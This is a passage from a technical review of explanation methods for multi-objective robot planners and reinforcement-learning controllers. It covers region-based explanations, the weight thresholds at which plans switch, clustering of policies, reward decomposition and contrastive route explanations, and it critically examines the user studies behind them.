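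| Compared with | CALM better or level | CALM worse |
|---|---|---|
| One curve per variable | 24 | 0 |
| One curve per variable plus surfaces for selected pairs | 13 | 11 |
| XGBoost, a black box of boosted trees | 9 | 15 |

CALM added about eight curves to the simplest model, while the model with pairs needed 14 or 15 surfaces. In a study, 25 participants answered 54% of questions about a model correctly using CALM's curves and 34% using the curve and surfaces of the model with pairs. All participants saw the two in the same order, so practice may account for part of the difference.

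The main argument for building the regions into the model is that the explanation then cannot differ from the model. Effector left 10% of the network's variance unexplained, and a safety certifier would have to worry about what that 10% contained. CALM's curves are the whole model, but they still have to be read carefully, because a change in one variable can move another into a new region. Between 6 and 7 a.m., CALM's temperature curve switches from its night version to its day version, so the forecast rises by 36 to 334 rentals more than the curve for the hour indicates. The plots mark such places with a dotted line, and a variable that interacts with many others will have many of them.

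Accuracy is one reason to explain the black box. Where XGBoost was better than the simplest model, CALM closed only about a third of the gap between them. Deeper trees closed about half of it in regression tasks but roughly doubled the number of interactions a reader had to follow. An operator may also have to keep a black-box controller because a supplier delivered it or a regulator has already approved it.

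CALM is also difficult to apply to controllers. It learns from examples with known answers, and none of the 24 datasets involved a machine acting in a loop. A developer could train it to imitate a controller's recorded commands, but small errors might lead the machine into states that the recordings do not cover. CALM's output also jumps at the border of a region, so a robot that sets its speed by the number of people in a corridor might switch repeatedly between two speeds when the count hovers around the threshold.

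For a component that only makes predictions, such as the chance that a corridor will be blocked, a developer can try both CALM and a black box. CALM took less than a minute to train on 19 of the 24 datasets. If it is about as accurate as the black box, there is little reason to accept an explanation that leaves out part of the model. For a learned controller that already works, explaining it region by region from outside is more realistic, provided that the developer reports how much remains unexplained.

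### How regions go wrong

Regions work best when an effect changes abruptly, as it does between clear and crowded corridors. If an effect changes at a constant rate across evenly spread situations, dividing them into k equal regions leaves 1/k² of the heterogeneity, so four regions leave about 6% and ten leave 1%. A reader would then learn more from a single plot of the two variables together. *GRANITE* accommodates this by letting the analyst ignore interactions between pairs of variables and split only because of interactions among larger groups.

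The best split by this measure may not be the one an operator needs. In the earlier drone fleet example, with four equally common altitude levels, countermeasures help less the higher the fleet flies, and not at all at level 4. The best single split is between levels 2 and 3, which leaves 20% of the heterogeneity. Splitting between levels 3 and 4 leaves 40%, so the search would not choose it first, even though this boundary matters most in practice because countermeasures stop being useful above it.

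Splitting can miss rare contexts. Suppose that urgency also lowers the robot's speed by 0.4 on wet floors, which occur in 2% of clear-corridor states. A split on wet floors would gain only about 8% as much as the earlier split on crowding. Herbinger and colleagues often stopped when a split gained less than 15% of what the previous one had, and this rule would leave wet floors in the clear-corridor region. Lowering the limit would not help much with a sample of 500 states, because it would contain only seven or eight such cases, and the group's experiments with GADGET required at least 40 situations per region, with some requiring 100. Analysts should therefore define regions by hand for contexts that matter for safety, based on a separate sample.

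Each additional level of splits leaves fewer situations in each region. Three levels can divide 500 situations into eight regions, which average about 62 situations each, and some will have far fewer. The average curve in a small region may then reflect a few unusual situations.

Boundaries can also move when an analyst repeats the search on other data. The CALM paper reports refitting the method on five overlapping parts of each dataset. For 71% of the 376 variables, all five versions used the same splitting variables in the same structure, or agreed that no split was needed. Thresholds that recurred were usually close together. For the other 29%, a single run would have made the result look more certain than it was. Correlated inputs can make thresholds less stable. In the GADGET experiment with a neural network, when the method used full curves, the range of thresholds across repetitions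 doubled as the correlation rose to 0.9. An analyst should repeat the search on resampled data and report how often each split recurs and how far its threshold moves. Retraining the system may also change the regions, because the new version can have learned different interactions.

Each of these methods explains one output at a time, and different outputs may need different regions. The robot's speed may depend on crowding, while the distance it keeps from the walls depends on the width of the corridor. If each output has two regions, they overlap in four combinations. The analyst can look for shared regions by adding up the heterogeneities of the outputs, as GADGET does for variables. To keep the result from depending on units, the analyst first divides each output's heterogeneity by its value before any split. Some shared regions will be finer than one of the outputs requires. This is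 worthwhile for the water tanks, because a reader who sees the two pump voltages under different conditions cannot tell which pairs of voltages the controller sets together.

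## Mapping how priorities change the system's plans

An engineer can divide the weights of a utility function into regions, just as the previous section divided situations. Within a region, the system keeps the same plan, and it switches to another when the weights cross a border. A small change in priorities may therefore leave the plan unchanged or replace it entirely. Anyone who sets the weights, or has to justify them, needs to know where the borders are.

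### Two routes and three weights

Wohlrab and colleagues give a small example in which their delivery robot can take two routes to its goal. The private route passes through a semi-private location, which adds 1 to intrusiveness, and a private one, which adds 2. It also has one partly blocked segment, which adds 1 to the collision cost. The public route disturbs nobody, but it is longer and has a fully blocked segment, which adds 2 to the collision cost.

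| Route | Length | Collision cost | Intrusiveness | u_t | u_c | u_i |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private | 3.414 | 1 | 3 | 0.147 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Public | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Each partial score is 1 minus the ratio of the route's cost to the worst route's cost. With equal weights, the private route scores 0.215 and the public route 0.333, so the robot takes the public one.

Wohlrab and colleagues list the scores for seven sets of weights but do not derive the point at which the choice flips. It follows from the table. The public route is the worst on time and collisions, so its total score is simply w_i, the weight on privacy. The private route scores 0.147w_t + 0.5w_c. The robot therefore switches routes where

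w_i = 0.147w_t + 0.5w_c

The robot switches to the public route at a privacy weight of about 0.13 if all the remaining weight goes to travel time, 0.24 if travel time and collisions share it equally, and 0.33 if it all goes to collisions. The weights interact, so the privacy weight needed to change the route depends on how the remaining weight is divided.

The chosen plan can contradict the order of the weights. With weights of 0.7 on time, 0.2 on privacy and 0.1 on collisions, the private route scores 0.15 and the public route 0.2. The robot then takes the slower route, although time has the largest weight. This happens because the routes differ by only 15% of the longest travel time but by the full range of intrusiveness.

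The switching points also depend on routes that the robot would never take. Suppose someone adds a detour of length 8 to the map, with a collision cost of 2 and an intrusiveness of 3. No weighting makes this detour the best choice, but its length becomes the worst travel time, which sets the scale for the others, so the time advantage of the private route shrinks from 0.147 to 0.073. If time and collisions share the remaining weight equally, the switching point moves from 0.24 to about 0.22. If all the remaining weight goes to time, it falls from 0.13 to 0.07. At weights of 0.9 on time and 0.1 on privacy, adding the detour would move the robot from the private route to the public one. An explanation that mentions a weight should therefore also give the worst costs that set the scale.

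The planner will never choose some sensible routes, whatever the weights. For example, a third route with a length of 3.8, a collision cost of 2 and an intrusiveness of 2 is shorter than the public route and less intrusive than the private one, so it is Pareto-optimal. Its partial scores are 0.05, 0 and 0.33, while the two original routes average 0.07, 0.25 and 0.5, which is higher on every objective. For any set of weights, the better of the two original routes scores at least as much as their average, so it beats the compromise. Ceyhan (2026) notes in *ParetoChat* that weighted sums generally miss such Pareto-optimal solutions. A planner instructed to find the shortest route with an intrusiveness of at most 2 would choose the compromise. If an operator asks why the robot never takes it, the correct answer is that the form of the utility function rules it out.

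### From sampled weights to groups of policies

Nobody can work out the borders by hand for a large map. Wohlrab and colleagues find them by experiment:

1. Draw many sets of weights, spread evenly over the possible combinations.
2. Compute the best policy for each set. The researchers used PRISM, a program that calculates probabilities and costs in Markov decision processes.
3. Write each policy as one row of a table, with its weights, its costs and the action it takes in each state.
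4. Reduce the columns to a few dimensions.
5. Group similar policies into clusters.
6. Fit decision trees that predict, for example, the action in one state from the weights.

Step 4 uses two methods. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the combination of numerical columns along which the rows differ most, then the next such combination at right angles to it, and so on. Multiple correspondence analysis (MCA) does something similar for categories, such as "at location 11, move to location 12". An engineer has to turn actions into numbers before using PCA on them. For the robot, the number is the distance it travels from a location, so moves to two different rooms get the same number if the rooms are equally far away.

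The larger test used a map with 69 locations and 194 connections. The researchers computed 215 policies, which fell into four clusters labelled collision-avoidant (34.9%), intrusiveness-avoidant (34.4%), fast (17.7%) and balanced (13%). The robot's behaviour around location L11 distinguishes the groups well. When privacy has a high weight and collisions a low one, the robot goes from L11 to a public location. When travel time dominates, it avoids L11. With intermediate weights, such as 0.3 for privacy, 0.3 for collisions and 0.4 for time, it goes from L11 to a private location.

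For the drone fleet, the researchers computed 200 policies, weighing the risk of destruction against the risk of missing a target. Their decision tree shows what the fleet does in the second segment at altitude 3, in tight formation and with countermeasures on. If the weight on avoiding destruction is below 0.82, the fleet descends two levels. Between 0.82 and 0.91 it keeps its altitude, and at 0.91 or above it climbs one level. Raising the weight from 0.5 to 0.8 would therefore not change this decision, but raising it further to 0.85 would stop the two-level descent.

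The three drone clusters contain 81.5%, 9.5% and 9% of the policies. These sizes mostly reflect where the thresholds lie, because the researchers spread the weights evenly, with about 82% of them below 0.82, 9% between the two thresholds and 9% above. The sizes don't show that the fleet takes risks four fifths of the time. Similarly, an even sample of weights for the two-route robot would produce 58% public and 42% private routes, whatever weights its owner uses.

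The clusters also depend on how the engineer represents the actions. Three clusters of drone policies scored best on the measure of cluster separation when actions were treated as categories, but five scored best when actions were treated as numbers, each containing between 16% and 25.5% of the policies. Wohlrab and colleagues chose the three because categories describe the policies more directly. This is a reasonable choice, but a reader who sees only the three clusters would not know that representing the actions differently gave five.

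The plots left most of the columns in place when they used numbers, and did better with categories:

| System and method | Columns | Columns left to read | Reduction | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot, PCA | 22 | 20 | 9% | 75% |
| Drones, PCA | 16 | 15 | 6% | 65% |
| Robot, MCA | 35 | 25 | 29% | 78% |
| Drones, MCA | 80 | 35 | 56% | 56% |

The last column gives the share of the differences between policies that a two-dimensional plot preserves. The drone policies had the largest reduction and also the largest loss, with 44% of the differences between them missing from the plot. The researchers did not test the plots with users and expect untrained readers to find them difficult.

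The weights always add up to 1, so they would correlate negatively with each other for any system. With two weights the correlation is exactly −1, and with three evenly spread weights it averages −0.5. The negative correlations in the plots therefore don't support their conclusion that stakeholders have to decide which objective to prioritise. Evidence that the objectives conflict has to come from the costs. In the robot's plots, policies with little intrusiveness do tend to have more collisions and longer travel times.

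The precision of the thresholds depends on how closely the sampled weights are spaced. With 200 evenly spaced values of one weight, neighbouring values are 0.005 apart. With 215 samples spread across three weights, the gap is about 0.05, which is too coarse to detect a shift from 0.24 to 0.22. Five objectives at the same spacing would require 10,626 policies. The robot's planner needed about 0.2 seconds per policy, so it could compute them all in about 35 minutes if the extra objectives did not slow it down. Many planners are slower. Wohlrab and colleagues recommend starting with a coarse sample, then sampling more weights near the thresholds.

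### Where a linear summary hides context

PCA works with correlations between pairs of columns. If an output is the product of two inputs, as in an earlier example, neither input correlates with it, and both would look irrelevant in a PCA plot. Wohlrab and colleagues acknowledge that PCA works best for linear relationships.

Both of their tests also used a single fixed mission, so the thresholds hold only for that map with those obstacles. Better mathematics would not remove this limitation. The table shows how much it can matter for the two-route robot, giving the privacy weight at which the robot switches to the public route as the obstacle there changes.

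| Obstacle on the public route | Rest of the weight on time | Rest split equally | Rest on collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.13 | 0.24 | 0.33 |
| Partial | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0 |
| None | 0.13 | 0 | 0 |

A zero means that any positive weight on privacy is enough. If someone removes the obstacle, the statement "the robot respects privacy once its weight exceeds 0.24" becomes false, even though the weights and the planner haven't changed.

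A decision tree can represent such a dependence because each split applies only within the branch above it. The tree can split first on the obstacle and then have a different threshold for each case. But the obstacle has to be a column in the table, and it has to vary in the sample. Suppose the obstacle is there on half of the days, time and collisions share the remaining weight equally, and the engineer leaves the obstacle out of the table. Then, below a privacy weight of 0.24, half of the policies take one route and half take the other, and no split on the weights can separate them. Wohlrab and colleagues' method allows columns for obstacles and private areas, and they recommend including these columns, but the obstacles and private areas do not vary in their own examples.

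In *ExTrA*, Cámara, Wohlrab and colleagues (2023) applied PCA and decision trees to software design, where the choices are components and settings instead of routes. They analysed several variants of each system, so their results show how the effect of a design choice changes with context. One system monitors patients and calls outside services to analyse data, notify a pharmacy or raise an alarm. In the original version, including an alarm service called AS3 made the system more reliable. In a variant where the researchers raised AS3's failure rate to 40%, including it made the system less reliable. If they had pooled both versions in one table without a column for the failure rate, the two effects would have partly cancelled out.

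Their other system was a computer network under attack by a virus, with well-protected barrier nodes between its less secure and more secure parts. The number of links among the secure nodes was an important variable when all traffic between these parts had to pass a barrier, but not when the researchers dropped this rule. The chance that a single attack succeeds was the most influential design variable in every variant, so a single ranking would have identified the top variable correctly but misplaced those below it.

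In the same work's patient system, PCA did not mark the maximum number of retries after a service fails to respond as relevant. Yet this variable was at the root of the decision tree for reliability, and systems with a maximum below two were much less reliable. The tree could include the variable because it was fitted to the whole table. An engineer who fitted a tree only to the variables that stand out in a PCA plot would miss it.

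PCA reduced the tables far more here than in the robot and drone tests. It removed 47% to 85% of the variables, and two axes preserved 73% to 99% of the variance. MCA added nothing of interest, and the clusters mostly repeated the trade-offs that PCA had already found. An engineer with mainly numerical design choices can therefore start with PCA and trees and leave out the rest of the pipeline.

Trees can also give the wrong route, because they split on one weight at a time, while the border between two routes under a weighted sum is usually slanted, since it depends on all the weights. For the two-route robot, the best single split on the privacy weight is at 0.24, and it gives the wrong route for about 8% of evenly spread weights. Further splits approximate the border in steps, but they make the tree larger.

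Each tree also covers only one decision. The drone tree describes one of 80 states, and the researchers are inconsistent about that state, writing both that risk-taking policies tend to avoid it and that all policies visit it. The inconsistency matters because a policy assigns an action even to states it never reaches. If the risk-taking fleet never flies at altitude 3 in the second segment, the rule that it would descend two levels there is correct, but an operator will never see it happen. Before presenting a tree, an engineer should check how often each policy enters the state.

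### Setting weights with the plans in view

People who choose weights seldom foresee how the weights will affect the plan. In *A quality-focused explainability approach for robot mission planning*, Nilsson (2023) asked seven people to find the best route for given weights using pen and paper, and attributed their difficulties to the arithmetic, the lack of time and the complexity of the problem. None of them could satisfactorily explain why a route was best unless only one objective counted.

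The thesis led to OBJUST, a 2024 framework that lets users see the consequences of weights while choosing them. In *What Impact do my Preferences Have?*, Wohlrab, Vierhauser and Nilsson describe how it works. The user moves sliders to compare the objectives in pairs, and the software converts the comparisons into weights. If time counts twice as much as safety and four times as much as privacy, and safety counts twice as much as privacy, the weights are 0.57 for time, 0.29 for safety and 0.14 for privacy. The software then shows the best route for these weights next to the best route for each single objective, with a table of costs and a short text that compares the routes. If the user dislikes the result, they can move the sliders and plan again.

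OBJUST divides each cost by its lowest value among the routes, rather than its highest, so a useless detour cannot move the switching points. However, the division is impossible if the lowest value is zero, as with the intrusiveness of the public route above. The choice of scale can also change the plan. In the researchers' example, one route has a length of 3.414 and a collision cost of 2, and the other has a length of 4 and a collision cost of 1. With weights of 0.8 on time and 0.2 on collisions, scaling by the lowest values selects the longer, safer route, while scaling by the highest values selects the shorter one. An engineer who copies weights between planners that scale costs differently may therefore get different behaviour on the same map.

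Seven people, four of whom had also taken part in the pen-and-paper interviews, tried the prototype on maps with 6 and 37 locations. They all strongly agreed that it let them accomplish their tasks, and their explanations of the routes improved from task to task. All seven found it helpful to see the best route and to compare it with others. Four found the comparison in words helpful. Only two found the list of important locations where routes diverge helpful, and four found it unhelpful, although participants in the interviews had considered such information crucial. Key decision points from a cluster analysis may therefore not help users if they are presented without explanation.

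The researchers call the evaluation a pilot study. It had no comparison group, so practice may explain part of the improvement. The study also measured whether people understood the routes, not whether they ended up with weights that matched what they wanted.

Ceyhan replaces the sliders with conversation. In ParetoChat, which he developed at the delivery company Just Eat Takeaway, a language model turns a plain-language request into settings for an optimisation program, runs the program, and explains both the result and the translation. The settings go beyond weighted sums, so a user can ask for a target level on one objective and may reach compromises that no weights would select. Ceyhan tested ParetoChat with a second language model acting as the decision maker, and scored each method's solutions using a hidden formula for the decision maker's preferences. ParetoChat needed to generate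 fewer solutions than established interactive methods, but the quality of its results was less consistent. When he applied it to past assignments of orders to couriers, it sometimes mistranslated a preference, so users need to see the settings and be able to correct them.

Even a well-chosen set of weights may suit only some situations. *Foundation Pareto Flow Policy for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a robot that should move fast when it has plenty of energy and carefully when energy is short. *What Lies beyond the Pareto Front?* (Osika, Zatarain Salazar and colleagues, 2023) cites research suggesting that people often form their preferences only when they face a choice. An operator who sets the weights once, when the battery is full, may be surprised by what the robot does later. It is safer to ask for preferences in several concrete situations and check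 whether one set of weights fits them all.

### Exploring the Pareto-optimal policies

A designer can compute many Pareto-optimal policies and let people choose among them, instead of fixing the weights first. Choosing is difficult when there are many solutions, and Osika and colleagues report in their survey of tools for this task that a problem with five objectives can have hundreds. A common display draws each solution as a line across parallel axes, one for each objective, and becomes cluttered when there are many lines. Analysts also use clusters and decision trees, as in the pipeline above, but solutions that achieve similar results may involve different decisions. Osika and colleagues found few systematic studies of what decision makers need from such tools.

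Most visual tools also present individual solutions without sensitivity analysis, according to *Parameter Space Analysis through Guided Visual Interpolations* (2025). A user may pick a policy without learning that a slightly different preference would have led to a very different one. For a weighted sum, the switching points show where the policy changes.

Exploring different priorities takes more computation with learned controllers. A planner can compute a new policy from new priority weights, but a network such as the one for the water tanks needs a new training run for each set. Training also involves chance, so two networks trained with the same priority weights may behave differently. An engineer should therefore repeat the training with unchanged weights before attributing a difference in behaviour to the priorities. Instead of training a network for each set of weights, the engineer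 can train a single network that takes the weights as an additional input.

Two policies can score nearly the same on their objectives and still behave very differently. *Objective-Behavior Alignment* (Mone, Osika and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a simulated submarine that has to balance a treasure's value against the time to reach it. The map has treasures on both sides, so neighbouring policies on the Pareto front, the boundary of what is achievable, may send the submarine in opposite directions. If one side were foreign waters, the direction would matter a great deal, but neither the value nor the time reflects it.

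To find such cases, the method records 50 runs of each policy, uses a neural network to turn the runs into a numerical summary of behaviour, and checks whether policies with similar results also have similar summaries. It then flags the pairs that differ most so that a person can inspect them. The method can't determine whether a difference matters, because that depends on preferences that nobody wrote into the objectives. For example, two equally intrusive routes for the delivery robot may pass through different people's offices, and those people would not regard the routes as interchangeable.

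In *TREX*, Rajapakse, Rosero and Dusparic (2026) look for the pieces of behaviour that produce a trade-off. One test system is a simulated two-legged runner that must balance speed against energy use, where long leaps are faster but use more energy than short strides. For each of three weightings of these objectives, they cut recorded runs into 20-step segments and group similar segments. They then train one network to imitate all the recordings and several others to imitate the recordings with one group left out. If leaving out a group lowers speed but saves energy, that group helps to determine the trade-off. If both objectives get worse, the network probably had too little good data to learn from.

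This gives an engineer a more concrete answer than a list of weights, because it connects a preference for speed with leaps that anyone can watch. But it compares imitations, all smaller than the original network. If the imitation trained on all the recordings trades speed for energy differently from the original, the result doesn't explain the original. The engineer should first compare the speed and energy use of these two networks under each set of weights.

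## Explaining the trade-off behind one decision

An operator who sees a robot turn left at a junction usually wants to know what the robot gained and gave up by turning left, given its current priorities. Engineers have two main ways to answer. For a learned controller, they can split the expected future reward into one part per objective and compare the chosen action with an alternative on each part. For a planner, they can compute other good plans and report what each would gain and lose compared with the chosen plan.

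### Reward decomposition

Many learned controllers estimate the total future reward that would follow each action they could take. This estimate, called the action value and written Q(s, a), assumes that the controller takes action a in state s and then follows its current policy. The controller picks the action with the highest value, but a single total doesn't show which objectives produced it.

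Reward decomposition keeps the objectives separate. Earlier researchers had used it to speed up learning, and Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues turned it into a method of explanation in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition* (2019). The designer writes the reward as a sum of named parts, and the controller learns a value for each part c:

Q(s, a) = Σ_c Q_c(s, a)

The controller still chooses by the total. To explain why it preferred action a₁ to action a₂, an engineer subtracts the values part by part:

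Δ_c = Q_c(s, a₁) − Q_c(s, a₂)

Suppose that at the junction, turning left beats turning right by 2 on progress and by 1 on risk, but loses by 2 on energy. The total difference is +1, so the robot turns left.

A reader can take in three differences at once. The reward for a program that plays the video game Dota 2 has more than ten parts, so Juozapaitis and colleagues define a shorter answer, the minimal sufficient explanation. It has two steps:

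1. Add up all the disadvantages of the chosen action. Then take its advantages, from the largest down, until their sum exceeds that total. These are the critical advantages.
2. Add up the critical advantages except the smallest. Then take the disadvantages, from the largest down, until their sum exceeds this figure. These critical disadvantages show why none of the critical advantages could be left out.

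In the example, the disadvantages add up to 2. Progress alone also gives 2, which only ties with them, so both advantages are needed. Step 2 then has no solution, because the energy loss of 2 would have to exceed the 2 from progress. Learned values rarely tie exactly, and when they do, an engineer can count the tie as enough.

If the battery is low and the energy loss grows from 2 to 4, the total difference becomes −1 and the robot turns right. The values for progress and risk are unchanged, but the energy loss now outweighs the two combined.

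| Energy lost by turning left | Choice | Critical advantages of the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0 and below 2 | Left | Progress |
| From 2 to just below 3 | Left | Progress and risk |
| Above 3 | Right | Energy |

Risk is a critical advantage only in a narrow band of battery levels, although the robot's estimate of the risk never changes. An explanation of the turn should therefore include the battery level, and ideally the level at which the choice changes.

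### Finding the decisions worth explaining

A system that runs all day makes more decisions than anyone can inspect. *Explaining Online Reinforcement Learning Decisions of Self-Adaptive Systems* (Feit, Metzger and Pohl, 2022) addresses this with XRL-DINE, a method that combines reward decomposition with flags on selected decisions. The idea of flags comes from *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Sequeira and Gervasio, 2019), whose method picks key moments from a controller's history and shows them as short video clips.

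The test system is a simulated web application. Its controller can add or remove servers. It can also turn a "dimmer", which sets the share of requests that receive optional content such as recommendations. Optional content earns money but takes computing time, which slows the responses. The reward is

R = 4 · satisfaction + 2 · revenue + 1 · costs

where satisfaction depends on the response time and costs are negative. XRL-DINE flags a decision when one part of the reward strongly favours a different action from the one the controller chose. It also flags peaks and troughs, which are states where every predicted next state is clearly worse or clearly better. A threshold sets how strong a preference has to be. Over 62,000 steps, Feit and colleagues could move the share of decisions with a flagged preference from almost none to all of them by changing this threshold.

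The first flag's name can be misleading. The 2022 paper calls it an "important interaction" and a later one calls it an "uncertain action", but both describe essentially the same calculation. The flag detects when the other objectives outweigh one objective's strong preference. A developer who uses it to find near ties will miss some, because two actions can have almost equal totals without any objective strongly favoring either.

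In one recorded episode, the number of requests rises. The controller cuts the servers from ten to eight and turns the dimmer from 0.1 to 0, giving up revenue for faster responses and lower costs. Adding a server continues to score best on revenue. At the thirteenth step the controller changes nothing, though adding a server scores almost as high. Satisfaction contributes most to the value of changing nothing, but that option would not have beaten adding a server without the much smaller difference in costs.

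The largest contribution can differ from the decisive one because XRL-DINE measures each part from that part's worst action. A tall bar in its chart shows that the chosen action is much better than the worst one for that part, but the decision depended on how the chosen action compared with the runner-up. Measuring from the worst action doesn't change the difference between any two actions, so a reader can find the decisive part by comparing the chosen action's bars with the runner-up's.

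Metzger, Laufer and colleagues (2023) tested the dashboard in *A User Study on Explainable Online Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Systems*. The 54 participants were software engineers in a broad sense; 82% were students or researchers, and 11% worked in industry. They answered eight single-choice questions about why the system was in a certain state, why the controller chose one action over another, and which goal it was pursuing. They got 76% right, compared with 21% for random guessing. The two hardest questions were about the choice between actions, with 61% and 63% correct. The 22 participants who passed all the checks on whether they had understood the instructions got 82% right.

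The participants solved about 0.67 tasks per minute, or one every minute and a half. The paper inverts this ratio and gives two thirds of a minute per task. They rated the dashboard's usefulness positively in 64% of answers and its ease of use in 53%, and almost a third had trouble learning to operate it.

The study had no control group. Metzger and colleagues argue that a comparison would have been unfair because people without XRL-DINE could only have guessed. But the dashboard also plots the system's states, rewards and actions, and participants may have been able to answer some of the questions from those plots alone. A fair comparison would have been a version with the plots but without the flags and the decomposed values. Without one, the study shows that most participants could read the dashboard, but not how much the decomposition helped. It also leaves out 23 people who started the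 questionnaire and did not finish.

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, by Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), provides better evidence on the decomposition itself. The researchers had 124 people without training in AI watch a program make 14 decisions in a simple strategy game. One group saw bars showing the parts of the expected reward. Another saw saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the screen that affect the program's estimates. A third group saw both, and a fourth saw neither. Participants then described how the program made its decisions, and those who had seen the bars, with or without the maps, gave significantly better descriptions than the rest. But when the four groups were compared separately, only the group that saw both did significantly better than the group that saw neither. No group got better at predicting the program's next move during the session.

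### Contrasting whole plans

The bars are in units of reward, which suits a developer who is tuning the weights. Most methods for explaining learned decisions serve developers, according to *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026), while other users need explanations they can act on. A planner with an explicit model can express its trade-offs in minutes and collisions instead. Sukkerd and colleagues use this to compare the chosen policy as a whole with other policies that the planner could have chosen. Their method has five steps:

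1. Compute the best policy for the given weights, and its expected cost on each objective.
2. For one objective i, set a target θᵢ that is better than the present value by a chosen amount.
3. Plan again, this time requiring that the cost on objective i is at most θᵢ. Keep the weights of the other objectives, and give objective i a very small weight.
4. If such a policy exists, report what it would gain and lose. If none exists, report that the chosen policy is already the best possible on this objective.
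5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for the other objectives.

Step 3 is a mixed-integer linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem in which some variables can only be 0 or 1. It mainly solves for the expected number of times the robot takes each action in each state. One set of constraints makes the robot leave every state, except the start and the goal, as often as it enters it. The 0-or-1 variables limit the policy to one action per state. Without them, the policy might have the robot choose between two doors at random, which is hard to describe and makes little sense for a delivery that happens once.

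The software then fills in a fixed sentence: the other route would improve certain objectives by stated amounts but worsen others by stated amounts, and the improvement is not worth the loss. For example, the other route might be five minutes shorter but have 0.4 more expected collisions.

The method can also find plans that no weights would select. With weights of 0.5 on time, 0.4 on collisions and 0.1 on privacy, the robot takes the private route from the previous section, which has an intrusiveness of 3. This route is already the best on time and collisions, so only intrusiveness can improve. With a target of 2, both the public route and the compromise route qualify. The planner selects the compromise because it is shorter than the public route and equal to it on collisions. The operator thus learns of a route that the weighted sum rules out, but the standard sentence would be misleading.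 It suggests that the robot rejected the compromise because of its present priorities, when it would have done so under any weights.

Someone also has to choose the size of the improvement in step 2. If it is too small, the alternative may be almost identical to the chosen plan, so the user learns little from comparing them, and if it is too large, there may be no such plan. Sukkerd and colleagues therefore allow a soft target, which the planner may miss at a penalty as long as the alternative is no worse on that objective than the chosen plan. They don't specify how to choose the target or penalty, but suggest that in an interactive system the target could come from the user's question.

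They tested the explanations with 106 people recruited online, excluding seven for invalid answers. Each participant received a list of prices, such as one dollar per second of travel time, and had to treat these as their own preferences. Participants then judged whether each of three delivery routes proposed by a robot was the best available for those prices. It was in half of the scenarios, while in the rest the robot had planned with different priorities. The control group of 49 saw the route on a map with its expected time, collisions and intrusiveness. The other 50 also saw one to three alternatives with the contrastive explanations.

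The explanations multiplied the odds of a correct judgement by 3.8, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.0 to 7.1. The paper also describes this as being 3.8 times more likely to be correct, but odds and likelihood are different things. The fitted model gives these chances of a correct answer for a typical participant and question:

| Robot's priorities | Without explanation | With explanation |
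|---|---|---|
| Same as the participant's | 68% | 89% |
| Different from the participant's | 44% | 75% |

Participants were therefore 1.3 to 1.7 times as likely to be correct. The gain was largest when the robot was pursuing the wrong priorities, which is when it matters most. Participants' confidence rose by 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 4. They were no less confident when the robot's priorities differed from their own, although they were wrong more often in those cases, so an operator's confidence is a poor sign that a plan suits them.

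The prices made the task easier than it would be in practice, because a participant who saw an alternative could calculate its total cost and compare it with the cost of the robot's route. Few people know how many minutes they would give up to avoid walking in on a colleague's meeting, and the study did not test whether the explanations help people make that trade-off.

### Tracing the trade-off to behaviour

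A comparison of costs does not identify which movements produce them. TREX, the method of Rajapakse and colleagues from March 2026, leaves groups of similar movements out of the training data for an imitation of the controller, as described in the previous section. For each objective it calculates the relative loss Δ, which is the drop in the return divided by the return of the full imitation. With two objectives weighted w₁ and w₂, the score of a group is

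|w₁Δ₁ − w₂Δ₂|

The score is high when leaving out the group helps one objective and harms the other, and low when both suffer equally.

For the two-legged runner with equal weights, the results were:

| Training data for the imitation | Speed return | Energy-saving return |
|---|---|---|
| All recordings | 1,781 | 2,129 |
| Without group 0 (short, slow hops) | 2,387 | 1,813 |
| Without group 1 (long, fast strides) | 2,206 | 2,004 |
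| Without group 2 (long, fast strides) | 1,273 | 2,360 |

As expected, the runner gets faster without the slow hops in group 0 and slower without the long strides in group 2. But leaving out group 1 made the runner 24% faster, even though the researchers describe that group's movements as long and fast too. In their discussion, they also reverse the result for group 0, reporting less speed and more energy saved. When speed had a weight of 0.75, leaving out any one group changed neither return by more than 5%.

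The imitations were sometimes poor. For a simulated swimming robot that mainly had to save energy, the full imitation had a return of 70 for speed, while the original controller had 51. This 36% gap is larger than the effect of leaving out any group, so the scores here reflect the imitation, not the controller. The published scores are also hard to compare between robots, because the runner's scores match the formula only without the weights, while the other robots' scores include them. Engineers can use TREX to choose which recordings to watch, but its scores are too unreliable to justify a design change on their own.

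Policy summaries help at an earlier stage, when people have to choose one policy from a Pareto-optimal set. Rajapakse and colleagues describe a 2024 method by Osika, Zatarain Salazar and two co-authors that summarises such a set by both the returns and the behaviour of its policies. It uses HIGHLIGHTS, an existing technique that finds important states in a policy's runs and shows what happened just before and after them. A user can then compare how two policies with similar returns act in those states. Rajapakse and colleagues object that important states reveal little about which behaviour produces the trade-off within a policy. The two methods therefore complement each other, since someone can use a summary to choose a policy and then use TREX to look for the movements behind its results.

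### Parts chosen by the designer

Reward decomposition can only show the parts of the reward that a designer wrote down. If nobody included noise in the robot's reward, no bar will show that turning left disturbs people. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) also points out that adding the objectives into one reward means the developer, rather than the people affected, settles the trade-offs in advance. Feit and colleagues warn that the parts can be hard to interpret when they depend directly on each other, because several factors then influence each bar.

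One option is to let the system find the parts of the reward itself. *Learning Independently-Obtainable Reward Functions* (2019) presents a method that splits a reward into parts, so that pursuing one does not also collect another. This reduces the overlap between parts, but someone still has to work out what each learned part means, and the method cannot add a concern that was missing from the original reward.

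Another reply is that a visible decomposition helps people criticise the designer's choices. Iturria-Rivera, Gaigalas and colleagues (2024) applied decomposition to the reward for a group of cooperating controllers that handle virtual-reality video over wireless networks (*Explainable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Extended Reality Codec Adaptation*). The reward combined the share of data packets delivered, the delay and the data rate. Comparing these parts showed that packet delivery contributed most to good performance. A developer who sees this can reconsider whether to keep the other two.

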